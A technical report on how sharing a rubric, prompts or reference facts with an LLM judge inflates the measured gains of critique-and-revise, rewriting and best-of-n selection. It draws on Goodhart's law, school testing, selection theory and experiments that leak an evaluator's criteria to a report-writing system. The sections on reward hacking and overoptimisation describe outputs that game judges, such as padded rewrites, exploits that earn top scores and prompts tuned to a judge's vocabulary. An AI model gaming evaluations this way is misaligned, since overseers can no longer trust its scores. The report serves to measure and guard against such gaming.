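# How much a shared rubric inflates the measured gains of critique, rewriting and best-of-n selection

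## How a generator comes to share its evaluator's rubric, and what inflation means

Language models answer requests that have no answer key, such as medical questions, college essays and research reports. Developers often try to improve these answers without retraining the model, either by having a model criticise and rewrite a draft or by sampling several drafts and keeping the best one. They then compare scores from before and after, usually with a language model as judge. The judge often uses the same written criteria that guided the rewriting or selection. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from fitting those criteria, or one judge's reading of them, while the answer itself has improved less or not at all.

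A rubric, a term borrowed from education, is a written list of criteria, often with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how rubrics are used with language models to score outputs, give feedback for rewriting, choose among candidates and provide a reward in training. For HealthBench, for example, a test built on medical dialogues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or about ten for each.

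### The three pipelines

In an invented dialogue, a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and the rubric has ten items worth one point each. An answer earns points for things such as saying what temperature counts as a fever, explaining that the dose of medicine depends on the child's weight, and naming the warning signs that call for a doctor. The model's first draft earns five points.

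In critique-and-revise, a model reads the draft alongside the ten rubric items, writes a criticism (the draft lists no warning signs and doesn't mention weight), and rewrites the draft to address it. The model can repeat this several times. After two rounds, the answer has a sentence on each of nine items.

Reward-model-guided rewriting replaces the written criticism with a score. A reward model is trained to score the quality of an output, and here its training data might be answers that physicians have already marked on the ten items. A rewriter proposes changed versions, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps a change if it raises the score. The rewriter doesn't need to see the checklist, because the scores indirectly reflect its content.

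In best-of-n selection, the model samples n answers, say sixteen, a scorer rates each one on the rubric's ten items, and the program keeps the highest-scoring answer without rewriting it. The average answer may score five points and the luckiest eight.

Whichever route the developer took, a judge now grades the final answer on the ten items and gives it eight or nine points, up from five. Some of that gain is surely real, since a parent is better off for reading about warning signs. But half a sentence about them buried at the bottom earns the same point as a clear list at the top. A rewrite can also become too long, or add a false statement that nobody foresaw, without losing points if no item covers these faults. Selection also favours the scorer's mistakes, because an answer that wrongly received a point is more likely to rank first.

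### What the generator and the evaluator can share

In this report, the loop judge is the judge or reward model whose feedback or scores guide generation. A held-out judge scores the final outputs and had no part in producing them.

The rubric text is the most obvious thing for a generator and its evaluator to share, and good practice leads developers to share it. A developer who wants sound medical answers writes down what a sound answer contains. It then makes sense to give that list to the model revising the answers and to use it for grading.

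Other channels are easier to miss. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines them in systems that retrieve documents and write cited reports. The paper calls it circularity when a developer builds components of the evaluation into the system being evaluated. One such component is the prompt template, the exact wording of the judge's instructions. Evaluators publish their templates so that others can reproduce the scores, and developers then use them as ready-made quality checks.

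A generator can also share its evaluator's reference facts. Many evaluations of reports check for "nuggets", short question-and-answer pairs that a good report should cover. A generator can arrive at the same nuggets without a leak by asking a model which facts matter. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, the system that Dietz and colleagues built generated the question of how much a court ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson. The human assessors had the same question on their list. Overlap should grow as evaluators use language models to propose nuggets and people only to filter them.

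The writer and judge may also share a model, since a team with access to one strong model tends to use it for everything. They may then make the same mistakes about quality. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour outputs from their own model family even when the criteria are objective. The writer and judge can share conversation history too. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran an essay-editing loop in which both could see earlier drafts and comments, so the judge read each new draft as a reply to its own advice. For comparison, they had the same essays scored by human raters and by an "offline" judge, which used the same model and rubric but had no history.

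Dietz and colleagues say that none of the routes they study assumes intentional subversion, and that borrowing ideas from an evaluation can make a system better. The size of the inflation needs measuring because a step that fits the output to the judge may also help the reader.

### Gain and inflation

The gain is the average score of the improved outputs minus the average score of the baseline outputs, under a stated judge and rubric. Because the same judge scores both, an extra point added to every score doesn't change the gain. The gain is inflated when the judge overscores the improved outputs but not the baseline ones.

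Inflation is the gain measured with the loop's own judge and rubric, minus the gain under an independent measure of quality. Careful human ratings are the usual candidate for that measure. Writing G for a gain, with the judge and the rubric in brackets, inflation splits into three differences:

- **G(loop judge, rubric) − G(held-out judge, same rubric)**: judge-specific inflation, the part that disappears when another judge applies the same rubric.
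- **G(held-out judge, same rubric) − G(held-out judge, independent rubric or none)**: rubric-specific inflation, the further part that disappears when the evaluator replaces or removes the rubric.
- **G(held-out judge, independent rubric or none) − G(humans)**: whatever model judges reward in common and people do not.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the three differences always add up to G(loop judge, rubric) − G(humans). Any of them can be negative. The split depends on the order of the steps, because a rubric may affect one judge more than another.

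None of this subtraction makes sense until all the gains are on one scale. The checklist runs from 0 to 10, a judge without a checklist may score out of 100, and physicians may use a seven-point scale. Even two judges who both score out of 10 can differ, if one spreads its marks widely and the other puts nearly everything between 6 and 8. A simple remedy is to divide each gain by the standard deviation of the baseline scores under the same measure, which expresses it in units of the ordinary spread between first drafts. With invented numbers for a batch of fever answers:

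| Measure | Baseline mean | Revised mean | Baseline standard deviation | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop judge, checklist (0–10) | 5.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Held-out judge, same checklist (0–10) | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Held-out judge, no checklist (1–100) | 60 | 69 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Physicians, no checklist (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Inflation here is 1.3 standard deviations, of which 0.5 is specific to the judge, 0.6 is specific to the rubric, and 0.2 is common to model judges. The real improvement from the revision was about a third of the gain in the loop judge's scores.

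Two cautions apply to any such table. The second rubric has to measure the same quality as the first. If a revision was meant only to correct the medical content, a rubric about bedside manner would show a small gain, but that shortfall would not be a sign of inflation. And if the physicians score with the ten-item checklist in hand, their ratings test whether the judge applies the checklist as a person would, but cannot show whether the checklist left something out.

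### Two early revision loops

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, then criticise and rewrite its answer four times. Each round used one of sixteen written principles, drawn at random. They scored the revisions with preference models, which are reward models trained on choices between pairs of answers. Those choices came only from people, so the scorers had no direct link to the sixteen principles. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. Bai and colleagues still advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", because such scores become less well calibrated at high values.

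Human raters can also apply a rubric that favors one of the models they are judging. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the finished models. The team wanted an assistant that explains its refusals instead of dodging the question, and it told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Another model in the comparison, trained on human feedback, had learned from older ratings that probably rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues suspect that the new instruction lowered that model's scores.

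The sharing went much further in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), where one model drafted, gave feedback and rewrote on seven tasks. For dialogue replies, the feedback step scored each reply on ten qualities, including relevance, safety and engagement, and the program returned the rewrite with the highest total, which combines critique-and-revise with selection. According to the paper's account of this task, the automatic judge then chose between the first draft and the final reply on the same ten qualities, and the human raters saw the ten as well. A GPT-4 judging prompt elsewhere in the paper names no criteria, so the exact set-up is uncertain. For inventing acronyms, the feedback covered five criteria, and the GPT-4 judge's prompt listed four of them.

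When GPT-4 wrote the dialogue replies, the automatic judge preferred the refined reply in 74.6 percent of cases and the first draft in 25.4 percent. Human raters preferred the refined reply in 54 percent of cases and the draft in 16 percent, and rated the rest equal. They also saw an improvement, then, but they were shown the same criteria that the refinement loop used.

The paper also averages gains measured on different scales. It counts the dialogue result as a gain of 49.2 points and averages it with gains such as 8.7 points in code optimisation, where the score is the percentage of programs the model managed to optimise. The dialogue score is a preference share, which measures how often one reply beats another but not by how much, so a slight but steady edge can push it close to 100.

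*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) repeated the experiment and suggests that weak first drafts may explain some of the improvement. A poor baseline makes a gain large without making it false, so this is a separate problem from inflation. The paper also reports a result more relevant to inflation. When the task was to write a sentence containing set keywords, refinement often just made the previous sentence longer, which is an easy way to fit in more keywords.

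### Goodhart's law and school tests

Bai and colleagues found that a model trained too long against its reward began to put stock phrases of reassurance into its replies to most hostile prompts. They called this "Goodharting", after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who argued in 1975, writing on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

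In the fever example, the number of checklist items covered is a fair guide to quality among ordinary drafts, because a writer who knows to mention the warning signs usually knows the rest of the medicine too. A reviser working through the checklist can add the warning signs without that knowledge, which makes the score a less reliable guide.

Education researchers measured this effect decades before anyone graded language models. During the 1980s, many American states and school districts began holding teachers and schools accountable for test results, and scores rose. By 1988 a critic, J. J. Cannell, had pointed out that almost every state reported above-average scores. A 1990 comparison with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a separate national test, suggested that the gains were partly spurious.

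For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large, poor urban district that had used one commercial test, "Test C", until the spring of 1986 and another, "Test B", from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for a third-grader in spring and each 0.1 is one month of schooling.

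In mathematics, the typical school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. Its score fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced Test C, then climbed to about 4.3 by 1990, so the official results showed a recovery. But when the 1990 pupils took Test C, they scored 3.83, four months below the 1986 pupils. Scores on the two tests were not directly comparable, because the publisher had set the norms for Test B seven years later and the two grade scales behaved differently. Koretz and colleagues therefore matched schools through national percentile ranks and converted Test C to the newer norms. After this adjustment, the typical school scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B, or nearly eight months lower by the average of school medians.

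The reading results were mixed. Scores on Test C had again dropped by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the typical school did equally well on Tests B and C. Scores on Test B had also hardly risen after 1987, so there was little official gain to inflate.

Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils had scored lower only because they did not try on a test that did not count. They gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same design, a few weeks after the official one. The results agreed to within one month of schooling, which suggests that lack of effort did not cause the lower scores. Changes in the schools' ethnic make-up could not explain the overall decline either, because the average make-up had barely changed.

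Nobody gave Test C in 1987, so the study can compare score levels in 1990 but not gains over the same years. *Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the district and the tests are not named, so outsiders cannot check the result. Koretz and colleagues had to promise confidentiality to get access, and one district withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk.

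Multiple-choice tests have a fixed marking key, so none of the gap between Test B and Test C comes from a lenient judge. The gap corresponds to the rubric-specific part of inflation. The parallel form, which had new questions of the same design, showed almost no gap, while a different test of the same subject showed a large one. If rubrics behave in the same way, rewording the ten items of the fever checklist would reveal little of the inflation, and an evaluator would need a second list that someone else wrote from scratch.

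## What selection theory predicts about inflated scores

Best-of-n selection is easier to analyse than revision because the loop judge chooses among the drafts without changing them. An evaluator who makes a few assumptions about the judge's mistakes can calculate how much selection should inflate scores and how much of that inflation a second judge would reveal.

### Normal errors

Suppose a model writes n drafts for one prompt. Each draft has a true quality Q, and the loop judge gives it the score S = Q + E, where E is the judge's error on that draft. Q and E are normally distributed with a mean of zero, so both are measured relative to the average draft. They are independent of each other and across drafts.

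Let mₙ stand for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The variance of the scores is var Q + var E, so the winning draft beats an average draft by

measured gain = mₙ · √(var Q + var E).

Among drafts with a given score, the average quality is that score multiplied by the slope of a regression of quality on score. When the error is independent of quality, the slope is var Q / (var Q + var E). The program picks the winner by its score alone, so the same slope applies to the winner:

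true gain = measured gain × var Q / (var Q + var E).

If draft quality and judge error each have a variance of 1, selecting the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts produces a measured gain of 2.50 and a true gain of 1.25. The other 1.25 is inflation, even though the judge's errors average to zero across all drafts. It arises because the top-scoring draft usually ranks first partly on quality and partly because the judge overrated it.

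Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect "regressional" and argue that no imperfect measure can avoid it. Sampling more drafts increases both the true gain and the inflation, but inflation remains half of the measured gain at any n.

### Adding a held-out judge

Now let a held-out judge score the winning draft. Its errors also have a variance of 1, and they correlate with the loop judge's errors at ρ. The gain it reports is

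held-out gain = mₙ · (var Q + ρ · var E) / √(var Q + var E).

With ρ = 0.5 and sixteen drafts, this comes to 1.87. The held-out judge removes 0.62 of the 1.25 points of inflation, or half. In general, a held-out judge with errors of the same size removes a share 1 − ρ of the inflation.

A correlation of 0.5 could easily arise from a shared rubric. Suppose half of the error variance comes from the checklist, which omits some things and overrates others, and half from each judge's own misreadings. Two judges with the same checklist share only the checklist errors, so their total errors correlate at 0.5. The 0.62 that disappears is then judge-specific inflation, and the rest would remain no matter how many new judges applied the same checklist.

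The model assumes that both judges score in the same units as quality. Real judges don't, so the previous section suggested dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the baseline scores. But a judge's errors also widen the spread of its scores, so standardising the gains can hide inflation when the judges are noisy. In the model, the three gains of 2.50, 1.87 and 1.25 become 1.77, 1.32 and 1.25. Inflation shrinks to about 0.52, and the held-out judge seems to have removed 85 percent of it.

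### The variances that count

Both variances describe drafts written for the same prompt, but developers often validate a judge on a mixture of easy and hard questions answered by strong and weak models. Suppose that quality has a variance of 4 in such a mixture and the judge's error has a variance of 1. The judge's scores then correlate with true quality at 0.89, high enough to pass validation easily. Sixteen drafts by one model for one prompt are much more alike. If their quality has a variance of only 0.25 and the error variance is still 1, the measured gain is 1.97 and the true gain is 0.39, so four-fifths of the measured gain is inflation.

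An error that adds the same amount to the score of every draft for a prompt doesn't change the gain, even if that amount varies between prompts. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that a judge with only this kind of error ranks the drafts in order of true quality, so selecting from more of them cannot systematically make the result worse.

A judge's bias can inflate the measured gain from revision even if it affects all first drafts equally. For example, if a judge scores bulleted lists too highly but no first draft contains one, the bias doesn't change the first drafts' scores. Once the reviser starts adding lists, the bias raises the scores of the revised answers only, and the measured gain includes that increase.

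### How true quality can fall

Under the normal model, selection always helps. The true gain is mₙ times a positive number, and mₙ rises with n. Even if the judge's errors correlate with quality, the slope is still constant. It turns negative if the judge overrates bad drafts strongly enough, but then selection does harm from the second draft onwards. Normal distributions cannot produce a gain that first rises and then falls. (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a more general theory that doesn't assume independent errors.)

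Heavy-tailed errors can erase the gain in quality from selecting high-scoring outputs. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one, so an extremely high score is most likely due to a large error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when one keeps only outputs above a score threshold and then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining outputs falls back to its level before selection. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among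 the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text from a language model. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were harder to classify. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors also have light tails. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

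Errors on a ten-item checklist cannot exceed ten points, so they cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a rare exploit can do the same damage. Suppose one draft in a hundred is poor but receives the top score, perhaps because it names every checklist item without explaining any. Best-of-n returns such a draft whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The table combines this exploit with the earlier example, in which both variances are 1 and the two judges' errors correlate at 0.5. In the last column, an exploit is one unit worse than an ordinary draft.

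| Drafts (n) | Measured gain, no exploit | Held-out gain, no exploit | True gain, no exploit | Chance of returning the exploit | True gain with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.92 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 | 47% | 0.41 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 92% | −0.76 |

At sixteen drafts the exploit removes about a quarter of the true gain, and at 256 the developer would do better to return a draft at random. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure "extremal", in which selection pushes the output into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds.

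Ordinary validation easily misses such an exploit. A random sample of 100 drafts has a 37 percent chance of containing no examples of it, and one or two bad cases hardly change the judge's overall agreement with human raters. A held-out judge would expose the fall only if it gave the exploit a lower score. If the checklist is at fault, another judge using the same checklist may also give full marks.

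### How far selection can move the output

Researchers often plot gains against how far a method has moved the model's outputs from where they started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the new process divided by its probability under the old one, and then averages over the outputs of the new process. For best-of-n selection,

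KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

where the logarithm is natural. That is 1.84 for sixteen drafts and 5.91 for a thousand. There has to be some such limit, because a draft can win only if the model has sampled it, so selection cannot make any draft more than n times as likely as before.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is so improbable that the n drafts rarely contain duplicates. This is usually true of essays and medical advice, but not of yes-or-no answers.

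The bound limits inflation only weakly. Wahi shows that if the judge's errors lie within a range of width M, the average error cannot change by more than M·√(KL/2). For errors that span ten points, the limit is 3.1 points with two drafts and 9.6 with sixteen. With twenty or more drafts, the limit exceeds the ten-point range and no longer constrains the inflation.

### The overoptimisation curves

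In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as selection intensifies. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

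The proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, calculated from the formula above, the gold gain from best-of-n fitted

gold gain = d · (α − β·d).

The curve starts with a slope of α and peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000 drafts. For reinforcement learning, which retrains the answering model using the reward model's scores, the slightly different curve d · (α − β·log d) fitted.

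The normal model is a special case of the best-of-n formula, with β equal to zero. Between 4 and 256 drafts, mₙ is always about 1.3 times d, so the true gain under normal errors is almost a straight line in d. Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants in much the same way, linking α to the regressional effect and attributing β mostly to the extremal one, because selection favours answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their example is a proxy that has learned, from answers of ordinary length, that longer is better.

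Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also raised the gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Larger answering models gained less from selection, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as for smaller ones, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

In this report's terms, the gold model is a held-out judge. Gao and colleagues point out that its errors may correlate with the proxies' errors, and that the experiment cannot measure any difference between the gold labels and what people want. If the gold model and the proxies share mistakes, the experiment understates the inflation.

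*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the results. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest gold gain a proxy can reach grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it.

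They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxies, the rule explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form can't be determined from those data. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Under either formula, each further improvement takes many times more data, and the best n depends on how well the scorer has been trained, so a developer cannot take a safe n from someone else's paper.

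Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to picking from independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the model at the start of this section. They also found that the gold scores for each of the four prompts they examined were somewhat lopsided, with the longer tail towards bad answers. The best of many drafts may therefore stand out less than mₙ implies.

### When more selection helps and when it hurts

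Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n with an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Their analysis replaces each score with its rank among the drafts, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. As n grows, the winner comes from ever closer to the top. The effect on true quality therefore depends on how average quality changes along the ranking, and Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four cases by what happens at its two ends:

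| Regime | Quality as scores rise from the bottom | Quality as scores approach the top | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward "grokking" | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Keeps falling |

True quality can turn more than once as n grows, even when the measure of quality is bounded, so the paper's main theorem, which allows at most one turning point, is too general. Suppose drafts are ranked from lowest score to highest, and the first 50 percent are bad, the next 45 percent good, the next 4.9 percent bad, and the top 0.1 percent good. The chance that best-of-n returns a good draft is 45 percent for one draft, 76 percent for four, 10 percent for 64 and 98 percent for 4,096, so the curve turns twice. The theorem does hold when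 quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, as it does with a single kind of exploit at the top. A developer who finds one peak in a test can't be sure it is the only one.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that was accurate except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower true reward. As n increased, true reward rose and then fell. They also tried a softer selection method, which picks a response at random but favors those with high scores. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 percent of responses, the softer method at its best setting gave about 10 percent higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They saw the same rise and fall with some trained proxies, including ones trained with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately corrupted.

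The method requires true quality scores for a sample of drafts to find the best n or the best degree of softness. It can therefore limit the damage from a flawed judge only if the developer already has an independent measure of quality.

### Why the bound does not cover revision

A reviser can produce answers that the model rarely samples as first drafts. Suppose only one first draft in a million has a separate sentence on each of nine items in the fever checklist. Best-of-n with sixteen drafts returns such an answer at most sixteen times in a million. A reviser that reads the checklist may produce one nearly every time. Its outputs would then have a KL divergence of at least 13.8 from the first drafts, and best-of-n would need at least about 2.7 million drafts to reach that divergence.

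Selecting among revised answers doesn't restore the bound. As Wahi explains, the bound then applies to the distance from the reviser's usual output, which may already be far from the first drafts. Capping the number of edits can't replace the bound either, because one added line of instruction can change a model's behaviour completely, while a long addition may change almost nothing.

Revision can also break the link between score and quality in a way that selection cannot. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting among existing cases from intervening in them. A reviser that adds the warning signs only because the checklist lists them is intervening on the score. They call this "metric manipulation", a form of causal Goodhart, and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades. The addition may still help the parent, but selection theory cannot predict how often, so the inflation from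 revision has to be measured.

### Weights, selections and prompts compared

Wahi's paper, published in September 2026, compares three ways of optimising against a judge: retraining the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting a prompt that the system reuses for later requests. It proves that if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, the first method's worst possible inflation is at least as large as the second's. How far a method can move from the first drafts doesn't alone determine which method can inflate scores most, because a method can move a long way without approaching the judge's mistakes, or reach a serious mistake with a small step.

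A worked example with five possible outputs illustrates this. Before optimisation, the average true quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One judge overrates two rare, poor outputs and gives the rarer one its highest score. Selection with this judge raises average true quality to 0.68 at eight drafts, but with more drafts it picks the rarer output increasingly often and quality falls towards 0.10. With a flexible method that stands in for retraining, quality peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The stand-in for prompt rewriting can shift the outputs in only one direction and by a limited amount, and it ends at 0.60, the best final result of the three.

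A second judge overrates the most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of all drafts. With this judge, selection and the stand-in for retraining make the results worse from the start. The restricted prompt method's true quality also falls, to 0.04, while the judge's average score rises to 0.87. Limiting how far that method could move helped only when the output the judge overrated was far from the starting point.

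These are exact calculations on invented numbers, with simple formulas in place of real training and prompts, so they cannot show how often either pattern occurs. Wahi also reports a case from a working system in which a rewritten prompt adopted the judge's favourite vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change.

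## Experiments that give the generator parts of the evaluation

A direct way to measure the effect of a shared evaluation is to leak it to the generator one part at a time and record how much the scores change. Dietz and colleagues did this in *Insider Knowledge* with a system that writes cited reports. They leaked the judge's prompts, then the list of facts the judge looks for, and then both.

### The task, the judge and the writer

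The reports answered 19 requests from a 2024 pilot task at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US standards agency NIST runs yearly tests of search systems. Each request contained a description of what the reader wanted to know and some background on them. The facts had to come from a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi, with machine translations into English.

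The rubric for each request was a list of 10 to 20 nuggets, which are question-and-answer pairs. Assessors wrote them without help from a language model after reading relevant documents in the original languages. Dietz and colleagues call these "gold" nuggets. Dietz (2026) explains in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the format is appealing because a judge can check each nugget separately, and anyone who disputes a score can trace it to a particular fact.

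The judge, Auto-ARGUE, uses the open model Llama-3.3-70B. For each sentence of a report, one prompt asks whether the sentence answers a gold nugget, and another asks whether the cited document supports the sentence. Four scores follow:

- **Nugget recall**: the share of gold nuggets that the report covers.
- **Nugget density**: the number of gold nuggets covered per sentence.
- **Relevant sentences**: the share of sentences that cover at least one gold nugget.
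- **Citation support**: the share of citations that support their sentence.

Crucible, the system that writes the report, also works from nuggets, but it generates its own (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). It retrieves documents, summarises each one, and writes questions and answers from the summaries. It then merges duplicates and keeps the best 20. For each question, it searches the documents for passages that answer it and condenses each passage into one sentence with one citation. It assembles the report from the sentences it assigns the highest confidence.

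Crucible and the judge both run on Llama-3.3-70B, so the writer and the judge shared a model and a question-and-answer format even before any part of the evaluation was leaked. A sentence that answered one of Crucible's own questions could also cover a gold nugget about something else. For example, the sentence on how many Roundup cases Bayer had lost also mentioned what the plaintiffs alleged.

### Leaking the judge's prompts

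In the first leak, Crucible put each candidate sentence through Auto-ARGUE's own citation prompt and discarded the ones that failed. Citation support rose by 18 to 20 percent over the unfiltered system, depending on report length. Dropping sentences whose source passage did not cover the intended nugget brought the increase to between 24 and 33 percent.

A similar filter used the judge's nugget prompt. Crucible did not yet have the gold nuggets, so it checked each sentence against its own nuggets. Nugget density rose by between 11 and 140 percent, and the share of relevant sentences by 3 to 7 percent. Part of the increase in density is arithmetic, because removing weaker sentences raises the number of nuggets per sentence without adding any facts. Nugget recall generally fell, because a filter can only remove sentences.

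These figures come from runs in which a bug kept the instructions in Crucible's prompts from reaching the model. With the bug fixed, Dietz and colleagues found a larger effect. The two checks together raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, while nugget recall fell from 0.584 to 0.562. With two other retrieval methods, citation support rose from 0.64 and 0.67 to 0.96. After inspecting the reports, Dietz and colleagues concluded that most of the original citations had not been wrong. They thought the filter favoured sentences whose support was easy to see in the source, which also helps readers. They also thought it quite possible that circularity caused the near-perfect scores.

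However, a system can get a near-perfect score without a leak. In *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, Dietz and Yang entered Crucible in a 2026 challenge without the judge's prompts. A version that copied sentences word for word from its sources scored 0.965 on Auto-ARGUE's measure of support, while a version that rewrote them scored 0.684. A copied sentence is almost certain to match its source. The best evidence of a leak's effect is therefore the change in score from switching the filter on, rather than a high score.

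### Leaking the nuggets

For the second leak, Dietz and colleagues replaced Crucible's own nuggets with the gold ones. Nugget recall rose by 44 to 59 percent. When Crucible had both the gold nuggets and the judge's prompts, all four scores reached 0.97 to 0.99.

The judge may still have scored these reports correctly. If assessors list fifteen facts that a reader needs and a system sets out all fifteen with sound citations, the reader has a useful report. The leak mainly makes the score a poor predictor of how the system will do without the list. Part of a report writer's job is to work out which facts matter, and a system that was given them hasn't shown it can do that for the next request. The same applies to a critique-and-revise loop that reads the evaluation rubric, although its developer may be able to supply a rubric for every future request.

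Reports may also get worse in ways the list doesn't cover. Dietz and colleagues compared two reports on the Roundup lawsuits, one from the basic system and one written with both leaks, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. The basic report had a wide range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and settlements. The other named the parties more clearly, and one team member trusted its citations more. The team chose and judged this single pair itself. The experiment had no systematic human ratings, so its percentages measure gains under the loop judge and can't be used to calculate how much of those gains was inflation.

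*Insider Knowledge* also tests whether just knowing how the evaluation works helps. Crucible, which its developers built with Auto-ARGUE in mind, beat GINGER, a nugget-based system designed for a different TREC task, by 16 to 100 percent, depending on the measure. This comparison is weaker evidence than the leaks, because the two systems differ in much more than their developers' knowledge. For example, GINGER's released code doesn't produce citations, so Dietz and colleagues had to add them afterwards. With the filters, they changed only one component of a single system.

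### The same filter under human assessment

Dietz and colleagues then entered Crucible in several tasks at TREC 2025. In the RAGTIME task, which asks for reports based on news in four languages, the citation filter raised Auto-ARGUE's citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, the RAG track, human assessors gave three versions of Crucible scores of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues inferred that the filter had exposed a weakness in the judge, which no longer detected differences that human assessors did.

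The comparison between the two tasks can't support a conclusion that strong, because the RAG track used different documents, requests and scoring. Its assessors checked only the first citation of each sentence and gave half a point for partial support (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). According to the Crucible team's own account, *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* (Dietz, Li and colleagues), all three versions had passed through the filter, and nobody manually checked the citations of an unfiltered one. The human scores from the RAG track therefore cannot show what the filter did.

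RAGTIME provides a better test. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) publishes both automatic and mostly human scores for the same short reports. Two of the Crucible entries form a matched pair. According to the descriptions submitted with them (TREC, *cru-ansR-bareconf-*, 2025; TREC, *cru-ansR-conf-*, 2025), both used the same model, documents, nuggets and selection rule, but only the second applied the judge's citation filter.

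| Crucible entry | Support according to Auto-ARGUE | Support according to assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.827 | 0.487 |
| With the filter | 0.946 | 0.541 |
| Gain | 0.119 | 0.054 |

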